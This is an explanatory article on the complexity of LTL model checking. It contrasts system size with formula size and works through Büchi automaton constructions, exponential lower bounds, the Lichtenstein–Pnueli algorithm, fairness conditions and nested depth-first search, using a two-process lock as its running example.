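# System size and formula size in the complexity of LTL model checking

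## The system, the formula and how their sizes are counted

Model checking is a family of automatic methods for deciding whether a computer system behaves as its designers intend. The user supplies a model of the system, usually with finitely many states, and a formula that expresses the intended behaviour. A tool called a model checker then either confirms that the formula holds or returns a counterexample, which is a behaviour of the model that violates the formula. Engineers have applied the method to hardware designs, communication protocols and device drivers. One well-known success concerns the Needham–Schroeder protocol, in which two parties exchange three encrypted messages to set up a shared secret. Merz recounts in *Model Checking* that the method exposed a severe flaw in the protocol some 17 years after its publication. In his small model, with two honest agents and one intruder,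 the model checker SPIN finds an attack that exploits the flaw in a fraction of a second.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is one of the most common languages for such formulas. Amir Pnueli brought temporal logic to the study of programs in 1977. An LTL formula expresses a property of a single infinite behaviour, for instance that every request eventually gets an answer. LTL model checking is the problem of deciding whether every infinite behaviour of a finite system satisfies a given formula.

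LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete, so most researchers believe it needs more than polynomial time. The standard algorithm's running time, however, is exponential only in the size of the formula and grows linearly with the system's state graph. Vardi, in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic*, reports that people in the field consider such a bound reasonable, "since the specification is usually rather short". Esparza, Kupferman and Vardi, in *Verification*, attribute the practical difficulty to the linear factor rather than the exponential one, because the system is typically much bigger than the formula. Whether this is right depends on how the sizes of the system and the formula are counted.

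### Transition systems and a lock

A transition system consists of a finite set of states, one or more initial states, a set of moves from state to state, and a labelling that lists the atomic propositions true in each state. An atomic proposition is a basic yes-or-no fact about a state, such as "process 1 is in its critical section". A transition system is often called a Kripke structure.

A path is an infinite sequence of states s0, s1, s2, … that begins in an initial state and follows a move at every step. Baier and Katoen explain in their textbook *Principles of Model Checking* (2008) that paths are infinite because the computations of parallel systems typically do not terminate, and a state with no way out is undesirable. The usual definition therefore requires at least one move out of every state. A program that halts also fits the definition if it is treated as repeating its last state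 forever.

In one example system, several processes share a lock. Each process is idle (I), trying to get the lock (T), or critical (C), meaning it holds the lock and uses what it protects. At each step exactly one process moves. An idle process may start trying, a trying process may become critical if no process is critical, and a critical process may release the lock and become idle. Two processes allow 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, and 8 of them, all but (C,C), are reachable from the initial state, in which both are idle.

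```
                (I,I)
               /     \
          (T,I)       (I,T)
         /     \     /     \
    (C,I)       (T,T)       (I,C)
         \     /     \     /
          (C,T)       (T,C)
```

The left letter in each pair gives the state of process 1. The ten lines are moves downwards, in which a process starts trying or enters its critical section. Four more moves, which release the lock, lead back up: from (C,I) and from (I,C) to (I,I), from (C,T) to (I,T), and from (T,C) to (T,I). The atomic propositions t1 and c1 mean that process 1 is trying and that it is critical, and t2 and c2 mean the same for process 2. For example, (T,C) has the labels t1 and c2, and (I,I) has none.

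### The formulas

LTL builds formulas from atomic propositions with the ordinary connectives "not" (¬) and "and" (∧) and two temporal operators, X ("next") and U ("until"). Write π for a path and π^k for the part of it that starts at position k, counting from 0. Then:

- π satisfies an atomic proposition p if p is among the labels of its first state.
- π satisfies ¬φ if it does not satisfy φ, and φ ∧ ψ if it satisfies both.
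- π satisfies X φ if π^1 satisfies φ.
- π satisfies φ U ψ if there is some k ≥ 0 such that π^k satisfies ψ and π^i satisfies φ for every i with 0 ≤ i < k.

The other operators are abbreviations. "Or" and "implies" (→) are defined from ¬ and ∧ in the usual way. F φ ("eventually φ") stands for true U φ, and G φ ("always φ") stands for ¬F¬φ, since φ always holds exactly when it never fails.

Suppose process 2 stays idle while process 1 cycles through (I,I), (T,I), (C,I) forever. This path satisfies X t1 and F c1. It does not satisfy t1 U c1, because neither t1 nor c1 holds in its first state, but it does satisfy X(t1 U c1). The path also satisfies G F c1, which means that process 1 is critical infinitely often, but not F G c1, which requires process 1 to stay critical from some point on.

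### Every path, or one bad path

A system satisfies a formula when every path from its initial states does. Demri and Gastin (2012), in *Specification and Verification using Temporal Logics*, call this the universal model-checking problem and define beside it an existential one, whether at least one path satisfies the formula. Negation connects them: every path satisfies φ exactly when no path satisfies ¬φ. A model checker can therefore answer the universal question by searching for a single path that satisfies ¬φ, and if it finds one, that path is the counterexample. (A system can fail a formula and its negation alike. Some paths of the lock satisfy F c1 and others do not, so the lock satisfies neither F c1 nor ¬F c1.)

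The most obvious requirement on a lock is mutual exclusion:

G ¬(c1 ∧ c2)

None of the eight reachable states carries both c1 and c2, so every path satisfies it. A lock that never let anyone in would satisfy it too, which is why one also wants a response property:

G(t1 → F c1)

The formula for "whenever process 1 tries, it eventually enters its critical section" fails on the path (I,I), (T,I), (T,T), (T,C), (T,I), (T,T), (T,C), and so on forever. Process 1 starts trying at the first step and never moves again, while process 2 takes the lock again and again.

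Nothing in the system rules this path out, though few people would count it as a realistic behaviour of a decent scheduler. The usual remedy is a fairness condition. Merz states one for a two-process resource manager, and in the notation of the lock it becomes

G F(t1 ∧ ¬c2) → G F c1

If process 1 infinitely often wants the lock while the lock is free, then it infinitely often gets it. The starving path breaks this condition, since the lock is free at (T,I) and (T,T) on every round. Every path that obeys the condition satisfies the response property. If process 1 is trying and never enters, then only process 2 moves, cycling through the same three states, so the lock is free infinitely often and the condition is violated. A weaker condition that protects only processes able to move *continuously* would not rule out the starving path, because process 1 cannot enter at (T,C).

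Merz's algorithm treats fairness as part of the formula, so the model checker receives "fairness condition → response property". This makes the formula larger but does not change the system's graph.

LTL cannot express every requirement, for example that from every reachable state, process 1 gets the lock on some continuation. This requirement concerns the existence of paths, so expressing it takes a branching-time logic such as CTL, which has operators for "on some path" and "on all paths".

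### Büchi automata

The search for a bad path recognises such paths with a Büchi automaton, which is a finite automaton that reads infinite words. The labels along a path form an infinite word, in which each letter is the set of atomic propositions true at that state. Some of the automaton's states are initial and some are accepting, and a transition relation gives the states it may move to from each state on each letter. A run on a word is an infinite sequence of states that starts in an initial state and follows the word letter by letter. An infinite run has no last state, so it counts as accepting if it visits some accepting state infinitely often. The automaton accepts a word if at least one of its runs on that word is accepting.

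His example for the formula F G p, "from some point on, p always holds", has two states:

| State | Letter with p | Letter without p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (initial) | stay in 0 or go to 1 | stay in 0 |
| 1 (accepting) | stay in 1 | no move, the run ends |

Let p mean that process 1 is not critical. On the starving path of the lock, a run can move to state 1 immediately and stay there forever, so the automaton accepts. On a path where process 1 is critical infinitely often, every run that moves to state 1 eventually ends, and the run that stays in state 0 never visits an accepting state, so the automaton rejects.

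The choice in state 0 is necessary because, as Vardi proves, no deterministic Büchi automaton, one with at most one run on each word, accepts exactly these words. If one did, it would reach an accepting state after finitely many letters of the word in which p always holds. If we insert a letter without p there and continue with p, the new word still satisfies F G p, so the automaton must reach an accepting state again. After enough such insertions, two of these visits must be to the same state, because there are only finitely many states. Repeating the stretch between them forever gives a word that the automaton accepts although p fails in it infinitely often.

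For every LTL formula there is a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the words satisfying it, at worst exponentially larger than the formula.

### The two sizes

The explicit size of a system is its number of states plus its number of moves. Schmitz (2015), in *Basics of Model Checking*, and Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper (2000), in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Branching-Time Model Checking*, both count this way. The lock with two processes has 8 states and 14 moves, so its size is 22. Demri and Gastin add the number of labels on each state, which makes 32. With a fixed set of propositions, the two counts differ by at most a constant factor. The description size, which is the length of the program or other text from which a tool generates the graph, can differ much more. Merz notes that the graph is typically exponential in that length.

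Schmitz defines the size of a formula as the number of nodes in its syntax tree, which is its number of operators and propositions. Mutual exclusion has size 5 (G, ¬, ∧, c1, c2), and so has the response property (G, →, t1, F, c1). With the fairness condition in front, the response property has size 16.

Esparza and colleagues count each distinct subformula once. The fair response property then has size 13, because t1, c1 and F c1 each occur twice in it. The difference between this count and the number of nodes in the syntax tree can be much larger. For example, if we start with p and replace the current formula φ by φ ∧ X φ ten times, the result has 21 distinct subformulas and 3,070 nodes. Esparza and colleagues explain that counting distinct subformulas is legitimate because a program can store each repeated part once and point to it. An upper bound exponential in this smaller number is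 also stronger than one exponential in the number of nodes.

### Complexity classes and what one holds fixed

Complexity theory sorts problems by the time or memory that solving them takes as the input grows.

- P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in time polynomial in the length of the input.
- NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
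- NLOGSPACE contains the problems that a nondeterministic algorithm, which may guess and succeeds if some sequence of guesses succeeds, can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length.
- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long it takes.

The standard example of a problem in NLOGSPACE is whether one node of a graph can be reached from another. As Vardi explains, the algorithm guesses a path one step at a time and remembers only the current node and the next. Three bits are enough to describe a node in the lock's eight-state graph. Allowing guesses does not enlarge PSPACE because, by Savitch's theorem, an ordinary algorithm can simulate a guessing one with at most the square of its memory.

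Each class in the sequence NLOGSPACE, P, NP, PSPACE contains the one before it. NLOGSPACE is provably smaller than PSPACE. Most researchers expect that P is too, but nobody has proved it. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it by an easy translation, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

If a problem is in P, NLOGSPACE or PSPACE, swapping its "yes" and "no" answers gives a problem in the same class, so for these classes the universal and existential questions are equally hard. Nobody knows whether the same holds for NP. This matters for LTL without X and U, where the only temporal operators are F and its dual G, as in both lock formulas. Demri and Gastin report that the existential problem for this fragment is NP-complete and the universal one is complete for coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates.

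PSPACE-completeness did not stop research groups from building LTL model checkers and using them successfully, and Demri and Schnoebelen (2001) ask what makes the problem feasible in practice. The common answer, they write, begins with the observation that the PSPACE bound concerns only the formula. Making that precise takes three separate measures, which Vardi defines:

- Combined complexity is the difficulty of the problem when system and formula both count as input.
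- Program complexity is the difficulty measured in the system alone, with the formula fixed. Schmitz calls it data complexity.
- Formula complexity is the difficulty measured in the formula alone, with the system fixed. Vardi's term is specification complexity.

Program complexity concerns checking a fixed formula, such as mutual exclusion, on ever larger transition systems, while formula complexity concerns checking ever longer formulas on a fixed system, such as the one with eight states above. Each fixed formula gives its own decision problem. The program complexity is in a class if all of these problems are, and it is hard for the class if at least one of them is.

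By these measures, the program complexity of LTL model checking is NLOGSPACE-complete and its formula complexity is PSPACE-complete. Program complexity treats the formula as fixed, so a factor exponential in the formula's size counts as a constant. Even a constant as large as 2^50 does not affect the classification, though it still affects the running time. The system is also measured by its explicit graph, not by the shorter program text that generates it, so an algorithm that is linear in the size of the graph can take time exponential in the size of the program.

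## How a formula becomes an automaton, and why it can grow exponentially

A model checker translates the negation of a requirement φ into a Büchi automaton, which can be exponentially larger than φ. The running time grows in proportion to the size of this automaton, so it can also grow exponentially with the size of φ.

One way to translate a formula is to build automata for its smallest parts and combine them. "And" and "or" are easy to handle, but "not" requires an automaton that accepts the complement, and complementing a Büchi automaton can make it exponentially larger. Vardi notes that the first proof that every LTL formula has an automaton worked this way, and that the resulting number of states can be a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the formula. Wolper, Vardi and Sistla found a direct construction in 1983, which Vardi and Wolper developed in a 1994 paper. It treats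 all subformulas at once, and the number of states grows at most exponentially with the size of the formula.

### Labelling a path with subformulas

*Constructing Automata from Temporal Logic Formulas* starts by checking whether a path satisfies a formula by hand, labelling each position with the subformulas that hold there, starting with the propositions and working up to larger subformulas. Nobody can finish this for an infinite path. But a correct labelling obeys a few rules, nearly all of which relate a position only to the next one, and a finite automaton can enforce rules of that kind.

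The closure of a formula is the set of its subformulas, including the formula itself. For t1 U c1 ("process 1 keeps trying until it is critical") the closure consists of t1, c1 and t1 U c1. An atom is a subset of the closure that could be the complete list of subformulas true at one position. It has to meet three conditions:

- It contains ¬ψ exactly when it does not contain ψ.
- It contains ψ1 ∧ ψ2 exactly when it contains both ψ1 and ψ2.
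- If it contains ψ2, it contains ψ1 U ψ2. If it contains ψ1 U ψ2 but not ψ2, it contains ψ1.

F and G need no conditions of their own, because they abbreviate formulas built from U and ¬.

The atoms are the states of the automaton. A run that is in atom A reads a letter that agrees with A on the propositions, and may then move to atom B if two rules hold:

- A contains X ψ exactly when B contains ψ.
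- A contains ψ1 U ψ2 exactly when A contains ψ2, or A contains ψ1 and B contains ψ1 U ψ2.

The rule for U comes from the identity ψ1 U ψ2 ≡ ψ2 ∨ (ψ1 ∧ X(ψ1 U ψ2)), which splits an until formula into a condition on the current position and a condition on the next. The initial states are the atoms that contain the whole formula.

The closure of t1 U c1 has eight subsets, and five of them are atoms:

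| Atom | Atoms that may follow | In the acceptance set |
|---|---|---|
| t1, t1 U c1 | the three that contain t1 U c1 | no |
| c1, t1 U c1 | all five | yes |
| t1, c1, t1 U c1 | all five | yes |
| t1 | the two that lack t1 U c1 | yes |
| (empty) | all five | yes |

The last column is necessary because the rules for moves still allow one kind of mistake, in which a run postpones the right side of an until forever. For example, the atom in the first row may follow itself forever. On such a run process 1 tries at every position and never becomes critical, yet every step satisfies the rule for U by postponing c1 to the next position. Wolper excludes these runs with one acceptance set for each until in the closure. The set for ψ1 U ψ2 consists of the atoms that contain ψ2 or lack ψ1 U ψ2, and an accepting run has to visit it infinitely often. This excludes every such run because, once an atom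 contains ψ1 U ψ2, the rule for U carries it into each following atom until ψ2 appears. If a run postpones ψ2 forever, then from some point on every atom contains the until and lacks ψ2, so the run never visits the acceptance set again.

The automaton accepts exactly the words that satisfy the formula. If a path satisfies the formula, labelling each position with the subformulas true there obeys all the rules and gives an accepting run. Conversely, on any accepting run, every formula in an atom is true at its position. The proof is by induction on the size of subformulas, and U is the only interesting case. If an atom contains ψ1 U ψ2, the acceptance set guarantees that ψ2 is in the atom at that position or a later one. The rule for U puts ψ1 in every atom before the first such position. These labels are correct by the induction hypothesis, so ψ1 U ψ2 is true.

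A generalized Büchi automaton has several acceptance sets. Wolper converts one with k sets into an ordinary Büchi automaton by making k copies of it. A run starts in copy 1 and stays in copy j until it visits a state in the j-th set, then moves to copy j + 1, or back to copy 1 if j = k. The accepting states are the members of the first set in copy 1. A run visits them infinitely often exactly when it keeps cycling through all the copies, which means that it visits every set infinitely often.

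### The exponential bound

A formula with n distinct subformulas has at most 2^n atoms, because an atom is a subset of the closure. It has at most n untils, so the ordinary Büchi automaton has at most n · 2^n states. This is less than 4^n, and the bound is usually written as 2^O(n), where O(n) stands for some constant times n.

For most formulas n is a generous exponent. The propositions and the temporal subformulas in an atom determine all the others, so "not", "and" and "implies" add nothing to the number of atoms. The negation of the lock's response property, G(t1 → F c1), is

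F(t1 ∧ G ¬c1)

which means that at some point process 1 tries and from then on is never critical. It has six distinct subformulas and so 64 subsets. Only t1, c1, G ¬c1 and the whole formula are free choices, which leaves 16 candidates, and 11 of these meet the conditions for an atom. With two acceptance sets, one for F and one for G, the ordinary automaton has 22 states.

### Building only the states that matter

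Two states are enough for this formula. The construction from atoms produces more because it assigns a truth value to every subformula at every position, even when the outcome doesn't depend on it. Demri and Gastin give a clearer example, X^n p, which says that p holds n steps from now. Its closure is p, X p, X X p and so on up to X^n p. Each of these n + 1 formulas can be true or false independently of the others, so there are 2^(n+1) atoms. They point out that a linear-size automaton exists. It counts n steps, checks p and then accepts everything, which takes n + 2 states.

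Wolper recalls that the original construction was exponential in the best case as well as the worst. It was fairly clear that one could do better on many formulas, but nobody wrote down how, probably because the matter seemed trivial and had no bearing on the complexity results. Gerth, Peled and colleagues, in *Simple On-the-fly Automatic Verification of Linear Temporal Logic*, published a practical algorithm in 1995. It first pushes negations inwards until they stand only in front of propositions. Each node of the automaton then has a list of formulas that must hold now and a list of formulas that must hold from the next position on. The algorithm works through the first list:

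- For ψ1 ∧ ψ2, it adds both parts to the list.
- For ψ1 ∨ ψ2, it splits the node into two copies, one for each alternative.
- For ψ1 U ψ2, it splits the node as well. One copy requires ψ2 now. The other requires ψ1 now and ψ1 U ψ2 from the next position on.
- If a node requires both p and ¬p, it discards the node.

When nothing remains to process, the formulas for the next position become the starting list of a new node, unless an identical node already exists.

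For F(t1 ∧ G ¬c1), the first node splits in two. One copy requires nothing now and the whole formula again from the next position on. The other requires t1 and ¬c1 now and G ¬c1 afterwards, and leads to a node that requires ¬c1 now and G ¬c1 afterwards, which follows itself forever. That makes three nodes. Two of them leave the same formula, G ¬c1, for the rest of the path, so if we attach the letters to the moves instead of the nodes, we can merge them:

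| State | Rest of the path must satisfy | Letter with t1, without c1 | Letter with neither | Letter with c1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (initial) | F(t1 ∧ G ¬c1) | stay in 0 or go to 1 | stay in 0 | stay in 0 |
| 1 (accepting) | G ¬c1 | stay in 1 | stay in 1 | no move |

On the lock's starving path, a run can move to state 1 when it reads the label of (T,I) and then stay there, so the automaton accepts the path.

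The worst case is still exponential, but Gerth and colleagues note that a tool can build the automaton while it explores the system. It can create a node's successors on demand and keep only those that match the system's current state, so it may find a violation after building only a small part of the automaton and the system.

Another approach separates translating the formula from the step that causes exponential growth. Vardi's *Alternating Automata and Program Verification* translates formulas into alternating automata. An ordinary nondeterministic automaton accepts a word if at least one of the possible successor states accepts the rest of it. An alternating automaton may require several successor states to accept the rest, so its run branches into several copies. For F p1 ∧ F p2, one copy waits for p1 and another for p2. The alternating automaton's states are the subformulas and their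 negations, so their number grows only linearly with the formula. An ordinary automaton is in one state at a time, so to simulate the alternating one, its state has to record the set of states that the copies occupy. An alternating automaton with n states can have exponentially many such sets.

Hammer, Knapp and Merz (2005), in *Truly On-The-Fly LTL Model Checking*, skip the conversion. Their search runs directly on the alternating automaton and the system, and generates these sets only as it reaches them. They report that this can save considerable time and memory for large formulas.

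### Formulas with no small automaton

For some short formulas, no translation can avoid the exponential. Cichoń, Czubak and Jasiński, in *Minimal Büchi Automata for Certain Classes of LTL Formulas*, calculate the exact minimum number of states for several families. One of them says that each of n events eventually happens:

F p1 ∧ F p2 ∧ … ∧ F pn

The minimum is 2^n states. That many are enough because the automaton can use one state for each set of events that have happened so far.

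An automaton for this formula needs at least 2^n states. Each set S of events gives a word whose first letter contains the events in S, whose second letter contains all the others, and whose remaining letters are empty. All 2^n of these words satisfy the formula, so the automaton has an accepting run on each. If it had fewer than 2^n states, the runs for two different sets S and T would be in the same state after the first letter. We can name the sets so that T contains an event that S lacks. Following the run for S through the first letter and the run for T from there on gives an accepting run on a word that contains the events in S and then the events outside T. The event that is in T but not in S never happens in this word, so the automaton accepts a word that violates the formula.

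The formula has size 3n − 1. For ten events that is 29 operators and propositions, and 1,024 states.

Cichoń and colleagues also give a family that needs 3^n states:

F(p1 ∧ X p1) ∧ … ∧ F(pn ∧ X pn)

Each event must at some point happen twice in a row, and the automaton has to distinguish three stages for each. F(p ∧ F p) is equivalent to F p because F includes the present position, so replacing X with F would bring the minimum back down to 2^n states. Relative to formula length, the smallest automaton grows more slowly in this family than in the first. A formula of size 29 covers only five events here, and its smallest automaton has 243 states.

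### A formula and its negation

A formula and its negation can need automata of very different sizes. Take a requirement with a deadline, which says that whenever p holds, q holds exactly n steps later:

G(p → X^n q)

An automaton for this formula has to keep track of which of the last n positions had p, and this takes 2^n states. For each subset S of the first n positions, take the word with p at exactly the positions in S, q exactly n steps after each of them, and neither p nor q anywhere else. If two of these words led to the same state after n letters, we could join the beginning of one to the end of the other, and the automaton would accept a word in which some p has no q exactly n steps after it.

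The model checker, however, needs an automaton for the negation, F(p ∧ X^n ¬q). A run of this automaton can wait in its first state until it reaches a p whose q will be missing, count n steps, check that q does not hold and then accept everything. That takes n + 2 states. For n = 20 the formula needs an automaton with more than a million states and its negation one with 22. A single violation is enough to refute the requirement, and nondeterminism lets a run pick out the right p and ignore all the others. An automaton for the requirement itself has to follow every p at once. (A deterministic automaton cannot pick out a p either, so it needs at least 2^n states even for the negation, which matters for probabilistic systems.)

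This is also why a tool negates the formula rather than the automaton. Negating the formula adds one symbol. Vardi notes that building the automaton for φ and then complementing it would cause a doubly exponential blow-up.

The negation of a requirement may need only a small automaton or an exponentially large one. If the requirement is that each of n events eventually happens, its negation says that some event never happens, and n states are enough, one for each event that might be missing. But if the requirement is that at least one of n events never happens, its negation is the formula F p1 ∧ … ∧ F pn, which needs 2^n states. Few people write such a requirement on its own, but similar conjunctions arise when a requirement comes with assumptions.

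### Requirements add up and assumptions multiply

A specification is often a list of requirements φ1, …, φm. Every path satisfies the whole list exactly when each requirement holds on every path, so the tool can check the requirements one at a time, and the total time is the sum of the times for each. Fifty response properties like the lock's require fifty searches, each with a two-state automaton. The total is the same if one search checks them all, because the negation of the list is ¬φ1 ∨ … ∨ ¬φm, and an automaton for "or" can place the separate automata side by side.

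Assumptions about the environment or the scheduler behave differently. A requirement that has to hold only under assumptions A1, …, Ak has the form (A1 ∧ … ∧ Ak) → φ, and its negation is

A1 ∧ … ∧ Ak ∧ ¬φ

A counterexample has to satisfy all of these on the same path, so the tool cannot test them separately. Proving A1 → φ alone would be enough, but this is a stronger claim and may fail even when φ follows from the assumptions together.

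Vardi's automaton for the conjunction of two formulas runs the automata for both at once, so each of its states includes one state from each. It also keeps a pointer to one of the two automata, which moves to the other each time the current one reaches an accepting state. It needs the pointer because one automaton might accept only at even positions and the other only at odd ones, so they would never be in accepting states together. The combined automaton has twice as many states as there are pairs, and each further assumption can multiply the number again.

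How much assumptions enlarge the automaton depends on their form. Suppose the lock's response property has to hold only if ten components all eventually start up. This adds F s1 ∧ … ∧ F s10 to the negated property. By the earlier argument for this family, the automaton then needs at least 1,024 states, and 2,048 are enough.

Now suppose the ten assumptions are fairness conditions, which require certain events to happen infinitely often, G F a1 ∧ … ∧ G F a10. Cichoń and colleagues prove that n such conditions alone need only n + 1 states. The automaton waits for a1, then a2, and so on up to an, and then starts again. If a2 happens while the automaton is waiting for a1, it can ignore a2, because a2 will happen again. This method fails for F s1 ∧ … ∧ F s10, because a component may start only once and the ten may start in any order. Combined with the two-state automaton for the negated response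 property, the ten fairness conditions take 2 × 11 = 22 states. In general, n fairness conditions multiply the number of states by about n, while n start-up assumptions multiply it by about 2^n.

A small automaton can take a long time to build. Cichoń and colleagues ran two translators, LTL2BA and Spot, on the formulas G F p1 ∧ … ∧ G F pn. Both found the smallest automaton whenever they finished. For n = 11, where the smallest automaton has 12 states, LTL2BA took more than three hours and Spot about four seconds. For n = 12, LTL2BA did not finish within a day, and Spot crashed at n = 19. These results are for old versions of both tools.

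The lock's own fairness condition has a stronger form, G F(t1 ∧ ¬c2) → G F c1. One such condition is cheap. On a path where process 1 tries and never enters again, c1 holds only finitely often, so the path can be fair only if t1 ∧ ¬c2 eventually stops happening too. The negation of the fair response property is therefore equivalent to

F(t1 ∧ G ¬c1) ∧ F G ¬(t1 ∧ ¬c2)

and three states are enough for this formula. A run first waits, then moves to a state that forbids c1, and finally moves to an accepting state that forbids t1 ∧ ¬c2 as well. The construction from atoms, applied without this simplification, gives 105 atoms and five acceptance sets, so 525 states.

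A conjunction of n strong conditions G F ai → G F bi, one for each of n processes, needs at least 2^n states if the propositions are independent. Suppose an automaton with N states accepts exactly the words that satisfy all of them. For each set S of processes, take the word that repeats this block forever: N letters in which ai holds for exactly the processes in S, then one letter in which bi holds for exactly those processes. This word satisfies every condition, so the automaton has an accepting run on it. In each block, the run must visit some state twice while reading the first N letters, so it makes a loop on those letters alone. Some state starts such loops in infinitely many blocks.

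If N were smaller than 2^n, two different sets S and T would have the same starting state. We can name them so that T contains a process i that is not in S. We can then insert the loop for T into the run for S every time the run is in that state. The new run still visits accepting states infinitely often, so the automaton accepts the new word. But ai now holds infinitely often and bi never does, which violates the condition for process i. N is therefore at least 2^n, so with twenty processes the assumptions alone need more than a million automaton states, although their formula has size 159.

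## Searching the system and the automaton together in time linear in the system

Orna Lichtenstein and Amir Pnueli's 1985 paper *Checking that Finite State Concurrent Programs Satisfy their Linear Specification* gives an algorithm that checks an LTL formula in time linear in the size of the system's state graph. The algorithm attaches atoms, the sets of subformulas that also serve as states in Wolper's construction, directly to the states of the system, without building a separate automaton.

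### The algorithm of Lichtenstein and Pnueli

The algorithm decides whether some path of the system satisfies a formula. To check a requirement, the user therefore gives the algorithm the requirement's negation, ψ.

1. The nodes of a new graph are the pairs (s, A) in which s is a state of the system and A is an atom that agrees with s on the propositions.
2. A move leads from (s, A) to (s′, B) if the system can move from s to s′ and the rules for X and U allow B to follow A.
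3. The algorithm divides the graph into strongly connected components. These are the largest sets of nodes in which every node can reach every other. A single node counts here only if it has a move to itself.
4. A component is self-fulfilling if, for every until formula ψ1 U ψ2 in one of its atoms, some atom in the component contains ψ2.
5. Some path satisfies ψ exactly when a self-fulfilling component is reachable from a node (s, A) in which s is initial and A contains ψ.

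For the lock, the negated response property is F(t1 ∧ G ¬c1), and the graph has 25 nodes and 44 moves. One component contains the lock states (I,I), (I,T) and (I,C), each with an atom that includes both F(t1 ∧ G ¬c1) and G ¬c1. The first formula requires process 1 to eventually try and then starve, but on a path that stays in this component, process 1 is idle forever. No atom in the component contains t1, so the component is not self-fulfilling. Another component contains (T,I), (T,T) and (T,C), each with an atom that includes G ¬c1. Every node in it satisfies t1 ∧ G ¬c1, so it is self-fulfilling and gives the starving path.

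Step 5 is correct for the following reason. An infinite path through a finite graph eventually stays inside one component. If the atoms along the path are correct labels, then every until in them comes true, and the component is self-fulfilling. Conversely, if a self-fulfilling component is reachable, a path can enter it and visit all its nodes infinitely often. Every until on this path then comes true, because the rule for U keeps it in the atoms until its right side appears.

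### The bound

Let m be the number of distinct temporal subformulas, meaning those whose main operator is X or U (each F or G subformula also counts as one). The state s fixes the propositions in an atom, and these together with the choice of temporal subformulas determine the rest of the atom, so each state occurs in at most 2^m nodes.

Each move of the system gives at most 2^m moves of the graph, rather than the 4^m that counting pairs of atoms would allow. This is because, given a move from s to s′ and an atom B at s′, exactly one atom A at s can come before B. A contains X ψ1 exactly when B contains ψ1. Whether A contains ψ1 U ψ2 depends only on smaller formulas in A and on whether B contains ψ1 U ψ2. We can therefore determine which formulas A contains by working up from the propositions.

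The whole graph is thus at most 2^m times as large as the system. For the lock the limit is 22 × 4 = 88, and the actual size is 69. Tarjan's algorithm of 1972 finds the strongly connected components in time linear in the size of the graph, and testing whether they are self-fulfilling takes at most a further factor of n, the number of distinct subformulas. With |M| for the size of the system, the running time is proportional to

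|M| · n · 2^m

The usual way of writing this is |M| · 2^O(n).

### Fairness in the search

Lichtenstein and Pnueli give four versions of the algorithm. One considers all paths, and the others consider only paths that meet a fairness condition:

- On an impartial path, every process moves infinitely often.
- On a just path, every process that is able to move from some point on moves infinitely often. This is also called weak fairness.
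- On a fair path, every process that is able to move infinitely often does so infinitely often. This is strong fairness.

These versions put the condition into the test on components, leaving the formula unchanged. *Modalities for Model Checking* (Emerson and Lei, 1985) describes such a test for a conjunction of k conditions of the form G F p ∨ F G q. Strong fairness has this form, since G F a → G F b means F G ¬a ∨ G F b. If every p holds somewhere in the component, a path that keeps visiting all its nodes meets all the conditions. If some p never holds there, a fair path inside the component must satisfy the matching q from some point on. The test then deletes the nodes where q fails, drops that condition and starts again on the components that remain. Each new round has one condition fewer, so there are at most k + 1 rounds.

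In the lock, the condition G F(t1 ∧ ¬c2) → G F c1 rules out the self-fulfilling component this way. No state in the component satisfies c1, so the test deletes (T,I) and (T,T), where process 1 is trying and the lock is free. This leaves only (T,C), which has no move to itself, so the component contains no fair path and the response property holds.

Putting k strong conditions for independent processes into the formula requires an automaton with at least 2^k states, while testing them on the components multiplies the running time only by a polynomial in k. This advantage depends on the form of the condition, since Emerson and Lei prove that the problem is NP-complete for arbitrary combinations of "infinitely often" and "from some point on".

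### The product with an automaton

The automata-theoretic version first translates ¬φ into a Büchi automaton, without using the system, and then forms the product of the system and the automaton. A node of the product is a pair (s, q) of a system state and an automaton state. It has a move to (s′, q′) if the system can move from s to s′ and the automaton can go from q to q′ when it reads the labels of s. The node is accepting if q is.

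The system violates φ exactly when an initial node of the product can reach an accepting cycle, meaning a cycle through an accepting node. The cycle together with the path to it is often called a lasso. Courcoubetis, Vardi and colleagues point out in *Memory Efficient Algorithms for the Verification of Temporal Properties* that this criterion works because the system places no acceptance condition of its own on its paths, so only the automaton's condition has to be checked.

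Lecture slides from RWTH Aachen give separate costs for the two steps. Building the automaton takes time exponential in the size of the formula, and searching the product takes time proportional to the size of the system times the size of the automaton. The overall bound is the same as before, but a tool can shrink the automaton before processing the system. With the two-state automaton for the negated response property, the lock's product has 13 reachable nodes and 24 moves, compared with 25 and 44 in the graph of atoms. All eight lock states occur with automaton state 0, and five of them also occur with state 1.

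### Nested depth-first search

There are two ways to look for an accepting cycle. One computes strongly connected components and looks for an accepting node in them. The other finds the accepting nodes and tests whether each can reach itself. Running a fresh search from every accepting node would take quadratic time in the worst case. Courcoubetis and colleagues avoid this with nested depth-first search:

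```
search(s):
    mark s blue
    for each successor t of s:
        if t is not blue: search(t)
    if s is accepting:
        seed := s
        check(s)

check(s):
    mark s red
    for each successor t of s:
        if t = seed: report a violation and stop
        if t is not red: check(t)
```

The procedure `search` explores the product from the initial node. After `search` has processed all successors of an accepting node, `check` looks for a path back to that node. The red marks stay from one call of `check` to the next, so each node turns blue at most once and red at most once, and the algorithm goes through its successors at most twice.

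An old red mark cannot hide a cycle, because of the order in which `search` finishes the accepting nodes. Suppose `search` finishes an accepting node f before another node g, and f can reach g. Let u be the first node on the path from f to g that is still unfinished when `search` finishes f. The node before u is finished, so u is already blue, and `search` is still working on it. Every node that `search` is still working on at that point can reach f, so f lies on a cycle.

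Let g be the first accepting node `search` finishes that lies on a cycle. If a red mark blocked `check` as it followed the cycle, the mark would come from an earlier accepting node f that can reach g. By the argument just given, f would also lie on a cycle, so g would not be the first.

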